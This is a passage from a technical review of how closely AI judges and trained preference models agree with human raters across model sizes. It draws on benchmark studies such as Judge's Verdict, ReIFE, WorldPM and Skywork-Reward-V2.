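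The AI judges may agree with each other more often than with voters because they share a bias that people don't have, but noise in the votes would produce the same pattern. If each vote had a 30% chance of going against the answer most people prefer, two judges that always chose that answer would agree with each other every time and with the voters only 70% of the time.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often two visitors agree on the same pair of answers. The Arena votes don't show this because each visitor votes on their own conversation. If 70% were the ceiling, the bounds derived earlier imply that two visitors shown the same pair would agree 58% to 70% of the time. That is far below the 81% agreement among graduate students on MT-Bench, but plausible for strong models that give similar answers. Collecting several new votes on each of a few thousand Arena pairs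 would show how much a larger judge could still improve.

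## Surveys of many judge models from one billion parameters upward

Several surveys, unlike the Arena comparisons, used items that more than one person labeled, so they can compare dozens of judges with people as well as with each other. The judges' tasks were grading whether an answer is correct, choosing the better of two responses, and giving a rating. AI preference labeling only requires choosing between responses, but the grading studies include the widest range of model sizes.

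### Grading answers against a reference answer

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges, including 43 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and 11 commercial models. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and gave the model's answer no, partial or full credit. Three experts graded the same 1,994 answers. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

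The table below groups the open models by total parameter count and gives each group's kappas with the experts.

| Total parameters | Models | Median kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 billion | 4 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.681 |
| 4–8 billion | 10 | 0.71 | 0.532 | 0.749 |
| 12–34 billion | 10 | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.812 |
| 42–78 billion | 12 | 0.77 | 0.500 | 0.811 |
| 109–405 billion | 7 | 0.77 | 0.712 | 0.813 |

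Agreement rises quickly with size among the smallest models, more slowly up to about 30 billion parameters, and hardly at all after that. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.812, while the best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 0.813 with about five times as many parameters. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.005, which is no better than grading at random.

These groups mix developers and release dates, so comparisons within a family are better evidence about size.

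| Family | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.005; 3B: 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730; 70B: 0.798; 405B: 0.790 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560; 12B: 0.686; 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532; 32B: 0.753; 72B: 0.785 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765; 120B: 0.756 |
| Llama 4 | Scout (109B): 0.768; Maverick (400B): 0.712 |
| GPT-4.1 (sizes unpublished) | mini: 0.703; full: 0.792 |

With about 2,000 answers, the margin of error on a kappa near 0.8 is roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Llama 3.1 70B and 405B are therefore tied, and so are the two gpt-oss models.

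The model families don't all level off at the same size. Qwen2.5 gained 0.22 between 7 and 32 billion parameters but only 0.03 between 32 and 72 billion. Gemma 3 gained as much from 12 to 27 billion as it had from 1 to 12 billion, and it has no larger model, so it is unclear whether the gains continue. Llama 3.1 has no model between 8 and 70 billion, so it could level off anywhere in that range. The best estimate for this task is that gains level off somewhere between 12 and 35 billion parameters.

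Mixture-of-experts models complicate comparisons by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion, and the two gpt-oss models use about 4 and 5 billion, so in both families the larger model had few or no extra active parameters. That would fit the idea that active parameters matter more for judging, which the Qwen3.5 results on Arena votes also suggested. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and scored 0.780, far above Llama 3.2 3B and slightly above the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the same release (0.749). This suggests that inactive parameters also help, at least in that family.

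General ability does not predict the ranking well. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 0.720, slightly below Llama 3.1 8B at 0.730. GPT-5 probably understands the answers at least as well, but it may apply a different standard for partial credit than the experts did, and kappa falls when a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people. The scoring method may also matter, because Han and colleagues averaged two grades from each judge, which can produce one-quarter or three-quarters credit, and the experts could not give those grades.

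Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. Their data support this for models above roughly 12 billion parameters, but size still makes a large difference among smaller models.

### A test of whether a judge resembles a human grader

Han and colleagues also asked whether someone could pick the judge out of a group of human graders by its pattern of agreement. They put the judge in a group with the three experts and calculate kappa for every pair. They then compute

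$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the experts, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. A judge with a $z$ between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Judges must also reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade.

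Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. The smallest open model to pass was Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters and had a kappa of 0.774. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 failed.

The name "super-consistent" is misleading, because $z$ measures how well a judge agrees with people, not how often it repeats its own verdict. Han and colleagues suggest that these four judges are either more reliable than individual people or blind to nuances that people disagree about. A simpler explanation is that the judges give the most popular grade more reliably than individual people do, whether or not they notice the nuances.

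The cutoffs are also less reliable than they look, because the standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. The published scores don't match the formula with 0.801 as the human mean, either. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, which should give a slightly negative $z$, but its published $z$ is +0.61, and the scores change sign at a kappa of about 0.78. The paper says that the human figures shift depending on which judge is in the group, which may explain the mismatch. Only the four super-consistent judges and GPT-4.5 have kappas above the fixed human mean of 0.801.

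### A wider gap on trivia questions

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) also measured correctness in *Judging the Judges*, but found that only the largest judges came near human agreement. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges (eleven language models and two text-matching rules) used reference answers to mark each answer correct or incorrect. The scores below are Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

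| Judge | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 0.60 | | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.78 | | 0.88 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87 and Gemma 2B 0.26. Thakur and colleagues put human agreement at 0.96, eight points above the best judge.

About half of that gap comes from the way they measured human agreement. The 0.96 comes from comparing each of three people with a majority that includes their own vote, while each judge is compared with a single person. As on MT-Bench, including a rater's own vote halves the apparent disagreement. Correcting for this gives a human-human score of about 0.92, so the best judges were roughly four points behind.

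The two grading studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thakur and colleagues tested no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, the range of most of the mid-sized models that did well in *Judge's Verdict*. Human raters also agreed more on Thakur's trivia answers (about 0.92) than on the answers in *Judge's Verdict* (0.80), and more consistent labels widen the gaps between judges' scores.

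Llama 2 is an exception because its 70B version did worse than its 13B version. Thakur and colleagues estimated that when the judges failed to apply the grading criteria, the 70B model called the answer correct 99% of the time, compared with 87% for the 13B model. The 70B model also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Greater size evidently did not eliminate this leniency, but Meta's later 70B models mostly avoided its effects.

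### Choosing between two responses

In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models as judges on the same task that AI labelers do. They gave each model a simple prompt and pairs of responses from four datasets, then averaged its accuracy over both orders of the responses. The Llama 3.1 models provide the clearest size comparison.

| Dataset | Pairs | Human agreement | 8B | 70B | 405B |
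|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 90% | 78.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 95% | 50.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench (subset) | 200 | 81% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| InstruSum | 411 | 100% | 66.5% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Average | | | 67.0% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

In the adversarial dataset, the response that fails to follow the instruction often looks better on the surface. InstruSum contains summaries written to meet specific requests, and human agreement on it is 100% because Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all raters agreed.

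Average accuracy rose by about 5 points per doubling of size from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and by about 0.6 points per doubling from 70 to 405 billion. Gains also slowed among open models tested on Arena votes, although the largest of those models came from a different developer. The prompt is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 15 ways of eliciting a judgment, including debates between copies of the model and separate analyses of each response, and average accuracy was 65.7% at 8 billion parameters, 82.1% at 70 billion and 84.2% at 405 billion.

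On both MT-Bench and InstruSum, agreement with human raters does not improve from 70 to 405 billion parameters, but probably for different reasons. On MT-Bench, the models level off at about the rate at which people agree with each other, so noisy human labels could be hiding further progress. On InstruSum, the models level off at about 80% even though all the raters chose the same response in each pair, so noise cannot explain the result. A new rater would not match every label, but would probably match well over 80% of them. GPT-4o matched only 81.3%. On this kind of task, agreement therefore leveled off while the judges were still making many mistakes.

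On LLMBar-Adversarial, the 405B model scored 3.8 points higher than the 70B model, a difference within the sampling error for 319 pairs. The best model on this dataset, o1-mini, reached 88.6%, so 83% was not the upper limit for judges.

Other families also improved with size, by varying amounts. Tülu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2, averaged 51.4% at 7 billion parameters, 57.8% at 13 billion and 70.9% at 70 billion. Yi-1.5 gained only one point between 9 and 34 billion. Llama 2 got worse with size on the adversarial pairs, falling from 49.5% to 36.4% and then 32.4%. The 7B model was essentially guessing. The larger models could recognize a polished response but not notice that it ignored the instruction.

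Comparisons across releases show how much factors other than size matter. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 averaged 62.9%, Llama 3 79.6% and Llama 3.1 82.9%. About a year of changes in training added 20 points at a fixed size, whereas making Llama 3.1 almost six times larger added 1.6. Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher than Llama 2 70B.

### Frontier judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested the newest judges in these surveys, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They ran the tests in March and April 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

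On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human choice most often, at 85.1% with human ties excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 84.8% and GPT-5.4 83.6%. Seventeen of the 21 judges scored between 82.5% and 85.1%, a spread not much larger than sampling error.

Judge models' agreement with human raters on MT-Bench has improved little in the three years since GPT-4 scored 85% in 2023, even allowing for the ties and contradictory verdicts that figure left out. The ceiling for MT-Bench is somewhere between 81% and 89%, so current judges may have little left to gain there.

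The same judges differ widely on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct response 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4% and Qwen 3 8B 64.5%, a gap of about two points, with a margin of error of about five, despite an almost ninefold difference in size. The best judges probably scored higher because they were better able to solve the problems themselves, an ability that depends heavily on newer training methods as well as on size.

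Several developers had a larger and a smaller model in the survey, but none of the models in the table below has a published parameter count.

| Larger and smaller model | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 83.6%, 78.8% | 81.2%, 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8%, 85.1% | 95.6%, 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 82.9%, 82.5% | 83.8%, 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0%, 83.1% | 75.1%, 73.8% |
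| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 83.2%, 80.9% | 66.7%, 67.6% |

In three of the five pairs, the two models are practically tied on MT-Bench. One of these pairs is GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, although GPT-4.1 mini trailed by 0.09 in kappa when Han and colleagues had it grade answers. A cheap model can therefore match an expensive one on preferences but still do worse at applying a grading standard.

Norman and colleagues turned off or tightly limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair. Reasoning would probably raise scores on JudgeBench, where working through the problem helps find the correct response. It would help less on MT-Bench if most of the remaining disagreement comes from the human votes.

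### Ratings and categories

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench. Most of its items require a rating or a category, such as how fluent a translation is or whether a comment is toxic.

Averaged over the datasets with graded ratings, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.43 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.50 for GPT-4o. The 70B model did better than the 8B model on 13 of the 15 sets of ratings. On datasets with categorical ratings, the average kappa was 0.21 for the 8B model and 0.28 for both the 70B model and GPT-4o. Two dialogue datasets give erratic kappas. Excluding them doubles the gap between the Llama models, with averages of 0.16 for the 8B model and 0.30 for the 70B model.

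Size helped, but the kind of task mattered far more. Llama 3.1 70B reached a correlation of 0.83 on ratings of mathematical reasoning and 0.14 on recent translations from English to German. On conversations that people had labeled safe or unsafe, the larger models did worse. GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.24 on the largest of these datasets, while OLMo 7B scored 0. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models chose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe". The stronger models may have followed their safety training more consistently.

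For items rated by several people, the researchers estimated an upper bound on agreement from how well one person's ratings matched the combined ratings. GPT-4o scored below this bound on the plausibility of replies in telephone conversations (0.66 against 0.80) but above it on recipes (0.78 against 0.65). The combined ratings include the person's own, so the bounds somewhat overstate how well one person agrees with the others.

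Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, looked more closely at two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Nine people and both judges scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, so many were presumably poor. Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama's three scores were identical for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen's were identical for 92.3%.

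Llama's and Qwen's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 and 0.340, compared with 0.967 between two people. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 10 points too high. The correlation between people is unusually high for ratings of this kind, so it would be worth repeating the study with other raters before relying on the exact size of the gap.

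The study had no large judge for comparison, so it can't show that size was the problem. When Han and colleagues tested the same two models, the correlations with the experts' average grades were 0.78 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. The answers being judged were very different in the two studies, but Han and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer, which Tiwari did not. Small judges may depend heavily on a reference answer. If so, the bend at 12 to 35 billion parameters would come at a larger size for judges that don't have one, as is usually the case for AI labelers.

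Small models can be as repeatable as large ones when choosing between responses, but repeating a prompt with the responses in the same order does not reveal position bias. In the survey by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges tested for this on MT-Bench, yet swapping the responses changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, compared with 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### A fitted curve for moral dilemmas

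None of these surveys fits a formula relating agreement to model size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) fits one for a different kind of human judgment, using 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The human data come from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

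Takemoto had each model decide 5,000 or 10,000 such cases. The cases varied nine factors, such as the ages of the people involved and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor $k$, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the model's choices on average, $m_k$, and compared this with the corresponding human effect, $h_k$. The distance between the model and people is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}.$$

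This distance fell with the number of parameters $S$ roughly as

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, since $10^{-0.10}$ is about 0.79. To halve the distance, the number of parameters must grow by a factor of

$$2^{1/0.10}=2^{10}=1024.$$

The factor is sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. It is about 550 for an exponent of 0.11 and about 2,200 for 0.09. When Takemoto accounted for differences in model family, release date and reasoning, the exponent was 0.12, which gives a factor of about 320.

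Size explains only about half of the variation in distance ($R^2=0.50$), and the small models scatter most widely around the curve. Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, and reasoning helped small models most. Release date made no detectable difference, but almost all the models came out in 2024 and 2025.

The data also don't establish that the curve is a power law. A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by a fixed amount, fits almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.47. The two $R^2$ values aren't strictly comparable, because the power law predicts the logarithm of the distance and the logarithmic curve predicts the distance itself. Neither formula allows for a distance that levels off above zero, so the fit can't show whether larger models eventually stop improving.

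The exponent should not be applied to preference labels, because the models in this experiment made moral choices themselves rather than assessing writing. $D$ also compares overall tendencies rather than individual decisions, so a model could have the same nine averages as people and still disagree with a particular person on many cases. Averaging over millions of decisions removes nearly all of the random disagreement between people, but that disagreement limits how high an AI labeler's agreement score can go. Even if a labeler's underlying errors shrank at the same rate, its agreement with individual raters would therefore follow a different curve.

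## Preference models trained at several sizes

Most of the models in the surveys judged responses by answering a prompt, so a small model could lose points for ignoring the instructions or favoring a response because of its position, as well as for misjudging the responses. Trained preference models avoid the first two problems because they judge one response at a time and their last layer outputs a score instead of text.

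Researchers can also train every size on the same pairs with the same settings, so the remaining differences come from the underlying language models. This makes the curves of agreement by size cleaner than those of prompted labelers. However, a trained model's agreement with human raters doesn't predict that of a prompted model of the same size, as the results for PaLM 2 XS on Reddit summaries showed.

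### Why the loss can fall while agreement stands still

Preference models are usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula treats $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ as the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss therefore depends on how far apart the two scores are, whereas agreement depends only on which score is higher.

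| Gap between the scores | Model's probability for its favorite | Loss if the human agrees | Loss if the human disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose a model matches 70% of human labels. If it is 95% sure of every choice, its average loss is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. If it learns to be only 70% sure, the loss falls to 0.61, although it still makes the same choices. The loss can also rise without the model matching fewer labels, if the model becomes overconfident.

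Disagreement among raters also sets a minimum loss. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, the lowest loss a model can reach is 0.50, by predicting 80% for the majority's choice. The loss on human votes must therefore level off above zero, while the loss on questions with known answers can keep falling.

### Early size curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven preference models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size raised agreement with held-out human labels by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

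Later models trained on the same Reddit data improved with size at quite different rates. The 1B and 6.9B models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* imply a gain of 2.2 points per doubling in size, while the four Qwen2.5 models that Afzali and colleagues trained imply 0.6. So the slope of even a clean size curve depends on the training recipe.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to labels of how helpful an assistant was in conversation:

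$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, almost the same as for summaries. But doubling the model adds only 0.5, so a model 100 times as large gains about 3 points, compared with 12 at the rate that Stiennon and colleagues found. Noisier labels are an unlikely reason, since noise would have shrunk the effect of data too.

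The formula describes only the helpfulness data. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries instead, they saw a fairly sharp change between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which made simple predictions difficult. They suggested that the change might be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters.

In 2021, when human labels were scarce, Askell and colleagues proposed training preference models first on votes from public forums and then on human labels. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the 2021 work showed that forum votes reduce the number of human labels a model needs, but it used only about 5,000 human preference samples and did not examine how the forum stage improves with scale.

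### WorldPM's three kinds of test

Wang and colleagues tried to fill that gap with far more data. They paired replies to the same forum question and labeled the one with more net votes as preferred. They then trained 7B models on 800,000 pairs from each source. The model trained on StackExchange, a group of moderated question-and-answer sites, matched 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on StackExchange's math site alone gave 62.9%, so the model learned something about what chatbot users like without examples of ordinary conversation.

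"WorldPM: Scaling Human Preference Modeling" describes a main experiment in which Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters were trained on about 15 million StackExchange preference pairs, using each pair once. It reports the models' Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets during training.

Three of these sets are adversarial, with one response that contains a planted factual error, or reads well but is off topic or incomplete. Six are objective, with known answers in coding, math, science, general knowledge and following exact instructions. The remaining three are subjective. Arena visitors labeled one, HelpSteer2's trained raters labeled another, and GPT-4 labeled the third with some human checking, so only the first two measure agreement with people.

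| Loss as the number of training pairs grew | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Fell slightly on two; rose on harder sets | Fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

Where the loss fell, it roughly followed a power law in the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Three model sizes are too few to establish a similar law for parameter count, although larger models generally had lower losses on the adversarial and objective tests.

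Wang and colleagues saw no notable gap between the 7B and 72B models on subjective tests, but they describe the 1.5B model as significantly different from both. The summary that these tests "do not demonstrate scaling trends" omits this difference. Wang and colleagues don't state in the text whether the 1.5B model did better or worse. Worse is much more likely, because small models agree less with human preferences than larger ones in nearly every other same-family comparison. If so, agreement rose with size up to about 7 billion parameters and then leveled off, as it did for many prompted judges.

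The accuracy tables cover only the two larger models, after further training on one of three preference datasets. Here is how often these models matched Arena votes and how often they picked the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

| Dataset for further training | Arena votes, 7B | Arena votes, 72B | Knowledge, 7B | Knowledge, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.8% | 65.5% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
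| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 61.6% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 74.9% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 66.0% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 79.3% |

The 72B model matched more human votes in all three cases, by 1.7 to 2.9 points, or about 0.7 points per doubling in size. Its score on the knowledge questions, which test whether a model can spot a right answer, rose about four times as fast, by about 2.6 points per doubling. Without the StackExchange stage, the 72B model's lead on human votes was smaller, at 0.2 to 2.1 points.

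### Style or noise

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective curves to style. They argue that Arena visitors and GPT-4 favor long, heavily formatted answers, and that models rely less on these features as they get larger and train on more data. If so, a larger model could judge the content better and still match fewer labels.

They tested this by adding style to the model's prediction. Let $D$ be the difference between the two scores, and let $Z$ list the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that

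$$R=\alpha D+\beta^\top Z$$

predicted the labels as well as possible. This gives every model the voters' own taste for style, so any difference that remains should come from content. With this correction, the 72B model beat the 7B model on Arena votes, though it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. The correction also mattered more for larger models and for models with more training, as the style explanation predicts.

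The models' results on held-out StackExchange votes support the same conclusion. Early in training, the models matched 82% of votes when voters preferred the longer reply and 57% when they preferred the shorter one. The first figure barely changed afterward, while the second kept rising. Larger models' choices also depended less on length, but even these models favored long replies more than the StackExchange voters did, so they were not neutral. They were getting closer to the preferences of one community, which presumably cares less about length than Arena's visitors do.

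Alternatively, the votes may be too noisy for any model to predict better. Some votes are plainly wrong. One Arena visitor asked for a proof or disproof of a statement about divisibility and preferred a false proof to a correct counterexample, while the StackExchange-trained model preferred the counterexample.

Still, noise can't explain why agreement stopped where it did. The 7B model trained on StackExchange matched about 63% of Arena votes, but the 72B model reached 68.3% on the same test after further training on RLHFlow, so any ceiling set by noise must be at least that high. Noise also wouldn't give the 72B model an advantage once the researchers correct for length. On held-out StackExchange votes, which also come from ordinary forum users, agreement kept rising with both model size and the amount of training data.

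Style doesn't fully explain the results either. Correcting for it made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, where the curve was just as flat. On Arena votes, the 72B model showed an advantage after the correction, but the loss still did not improve with more StackExchange data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways. Qwen's model card, *WorldPM-72B*, offers the broader explanation that a subjective score averages many qualities, some of which improve with scale while others get worse.

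The accuracy tables also allow a rough estimate of how much style matters. Among models that skipped the StackExchange stage, correcting for style raises the 72B model's average lead on Arena votes from 1.2 to 1.8 points. Among models that went through that stage, the lead is 2.3 points with or without the correction. The correction therefore adds at most 0.6 points, which is small compared with the nine-point lead on knowledge questions.

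The best explanation for most of the flatness is that WorldPM was trained on one group's preferences and tested on another's. Style is the easiest part of that mismatch to measure. Noise also shrinks any remaining gains, which is probably why agreement with human votes improves more slowly than performance on knowledge tests, even after further training on labels closer to those in the test.

The same mismatch affects tests that use AI judges. The researchers had the 7B and 72B models each pick the best of 256 responses, and the 72B model chose shorter ones. Its picks clearly won on Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, where the judge favors long answers, the two models' picks scored about the same until the researchers controlled for length.

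### Later models on the same human votes

If the mismatch is the main problem, agreement should rise with size when the training labels resemble the test labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained seven models on the same 26 million preference pairs, drawn from more than 40 public collections. People checked a small part of the pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models used those examples to filter and relabel the rest.

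*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller comparison, with two models. They were trained on 186,000 chatbot responses to predict how satisfied the user was on a four-step scale, instead of comparing pairs. The researchers inferred satisfaction from the conversation, mainly the user's next message. Both teams tested on PPE, which has separate sets for human votes and for correct answers.

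| Model | Human votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 1B | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| WildReward, Qwen3 4B | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| WildReward, Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 65.6% |

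Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, agreement with human votes rose with each increase in size, by about 1.4 points per doubling. That is twice the rate of the WorldPM models, but over a lower range of sizes, where gains are usually larger. The last doubling, from 4 to 8 billion parameters, added 1.1 points. In all three families, scores improved more on tests with correct answers than on tests of agreement with human votes, a weaker form of the contrast found in WorldPM.

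Training data mattered more than model size. The 1.7B Skywork model matched 67.6% of the votes, about the same as a prompted GPT-4o, while two older 70B preference models matched 64.2%. Adding unchecked data barely helped, which Liu and colleagues see as partly consistent with WorldPM's flat curves on subjective evaluations.

The Llama 3.1 8B result is somewhat suspicious. It is 8.2 points above the 3B model's and 6.7 points above that of the Qwen3 model of the same size, which had the same training data. Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a different release from the two smaller Llama models, which may explain part of the jump. Some Arena votes in the test may also appear in one of the 40 public collections, which would raise the score of any model that memorized them.

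If the 77.3% is genuine, the ceiling on agreement with these votes is at least that high, above the 70% that good prompted judges reach. By the bounds derived earlier, two visitors shown the same pair would then have to agree at least 65% of the time. Even without this model, the Qwen3 results show that agreement can rise above the level where WorldPM's curves flattened.

Two other studies appear to support WorldPM, but neither is strong evidence. *Beyond Correctness* found no consistent advantage for models with 27 billion parameters over ones with 8 billion on a benchmark of subjective writing preferences. But the standard preference models in that test were right only 52.7% of the time on average, which is so close to guessing that comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Models that wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8%, so the labels were predictable.

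Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that preference models that output only a score improve little between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while those that write a critique before choosing improve a lot. Their critique-writing models matched 73.8% of the human labels in HelpSteer3 at 7 billion parameters and 83.2% at 32 billion. However, the score-only models came from different developers with different data. The critique-writing models also started out unequal. Before this training, the 7B model matched 60.0% of the labels and the 32B model 73.8%, so training narrowed the gap from about 14 points to 9. Most of the 8B score-only models beat the trained 7B critique writer by several points, so part of the critique writers' greater improvement with size comes from a low starting point.

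Performance usually improves more regularly with model size when the target has a definite answer. In *CodeScaler* (2026), preference models for computer code with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from subtly wrong ones. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a loss that follows a power law in parameters almost perfectly ($R^2=0.989$). Its models learn to tell the outputs of different policies apart, a task on which raters can't disagree.

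In *SoliReward* (2025), preference models for generated video improved by up to 5 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters on material unlike their training data, but improved little between 8 and 14 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest model needed more data, or more varied data, than they had. A plateau in trained models can therefore result from limited data, as well as from noise or a mismatch in taste.

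### Larger preference models as trainers

Developers care about agreement mainly because they will use the labels to train a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured both agreement and how well the resulting policies performed in creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Reddit votes for stories, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. They then used it to label training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a policy on each judge's preferences.

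Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. When judges gave verdicts without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter (4B) policy reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time.

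Greater accuracy on a fixed test did not have the same effect. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the 32B model's labels more often at every size than judges that answered directly, but the policies trained with them peaked at a lower rating in seven of eight comparisons. During the training of one 4B judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

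The 32B model, which answers without reasoning, also picked the winners behind these ratings, so the ratings measure how well each policy satisfies that model's preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different Qwen3 model to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred the one trained by the direct-answer judge in 42 of 80 cases. No human rater compared the stories. In one of the winning policies, 94% of the stories began with the same line, which human readers might have penalized more than the evaluator did.

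## What raises agreement without a larger model

On Reddit summaries, replacing PaLM 2 S with PaLM 2 L raised agreement with human raters by 4.2 points, and replacing XS with L raised it by 15.3. Developers can instead keep the same model and change its prompt, train it to judge, read its internal values instead of its verdict, or combine it with other models. Some of these changes raise agreement as much as a larger model does, but the biggest gains were measured on unusual test data.

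### Prompts and examples

Lee and colleagues tested eleven prompts with PaLM 2 L on summaries, and ten of the same prompts on chatbot conversations where a human rater had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful response. The table shows some of the results.

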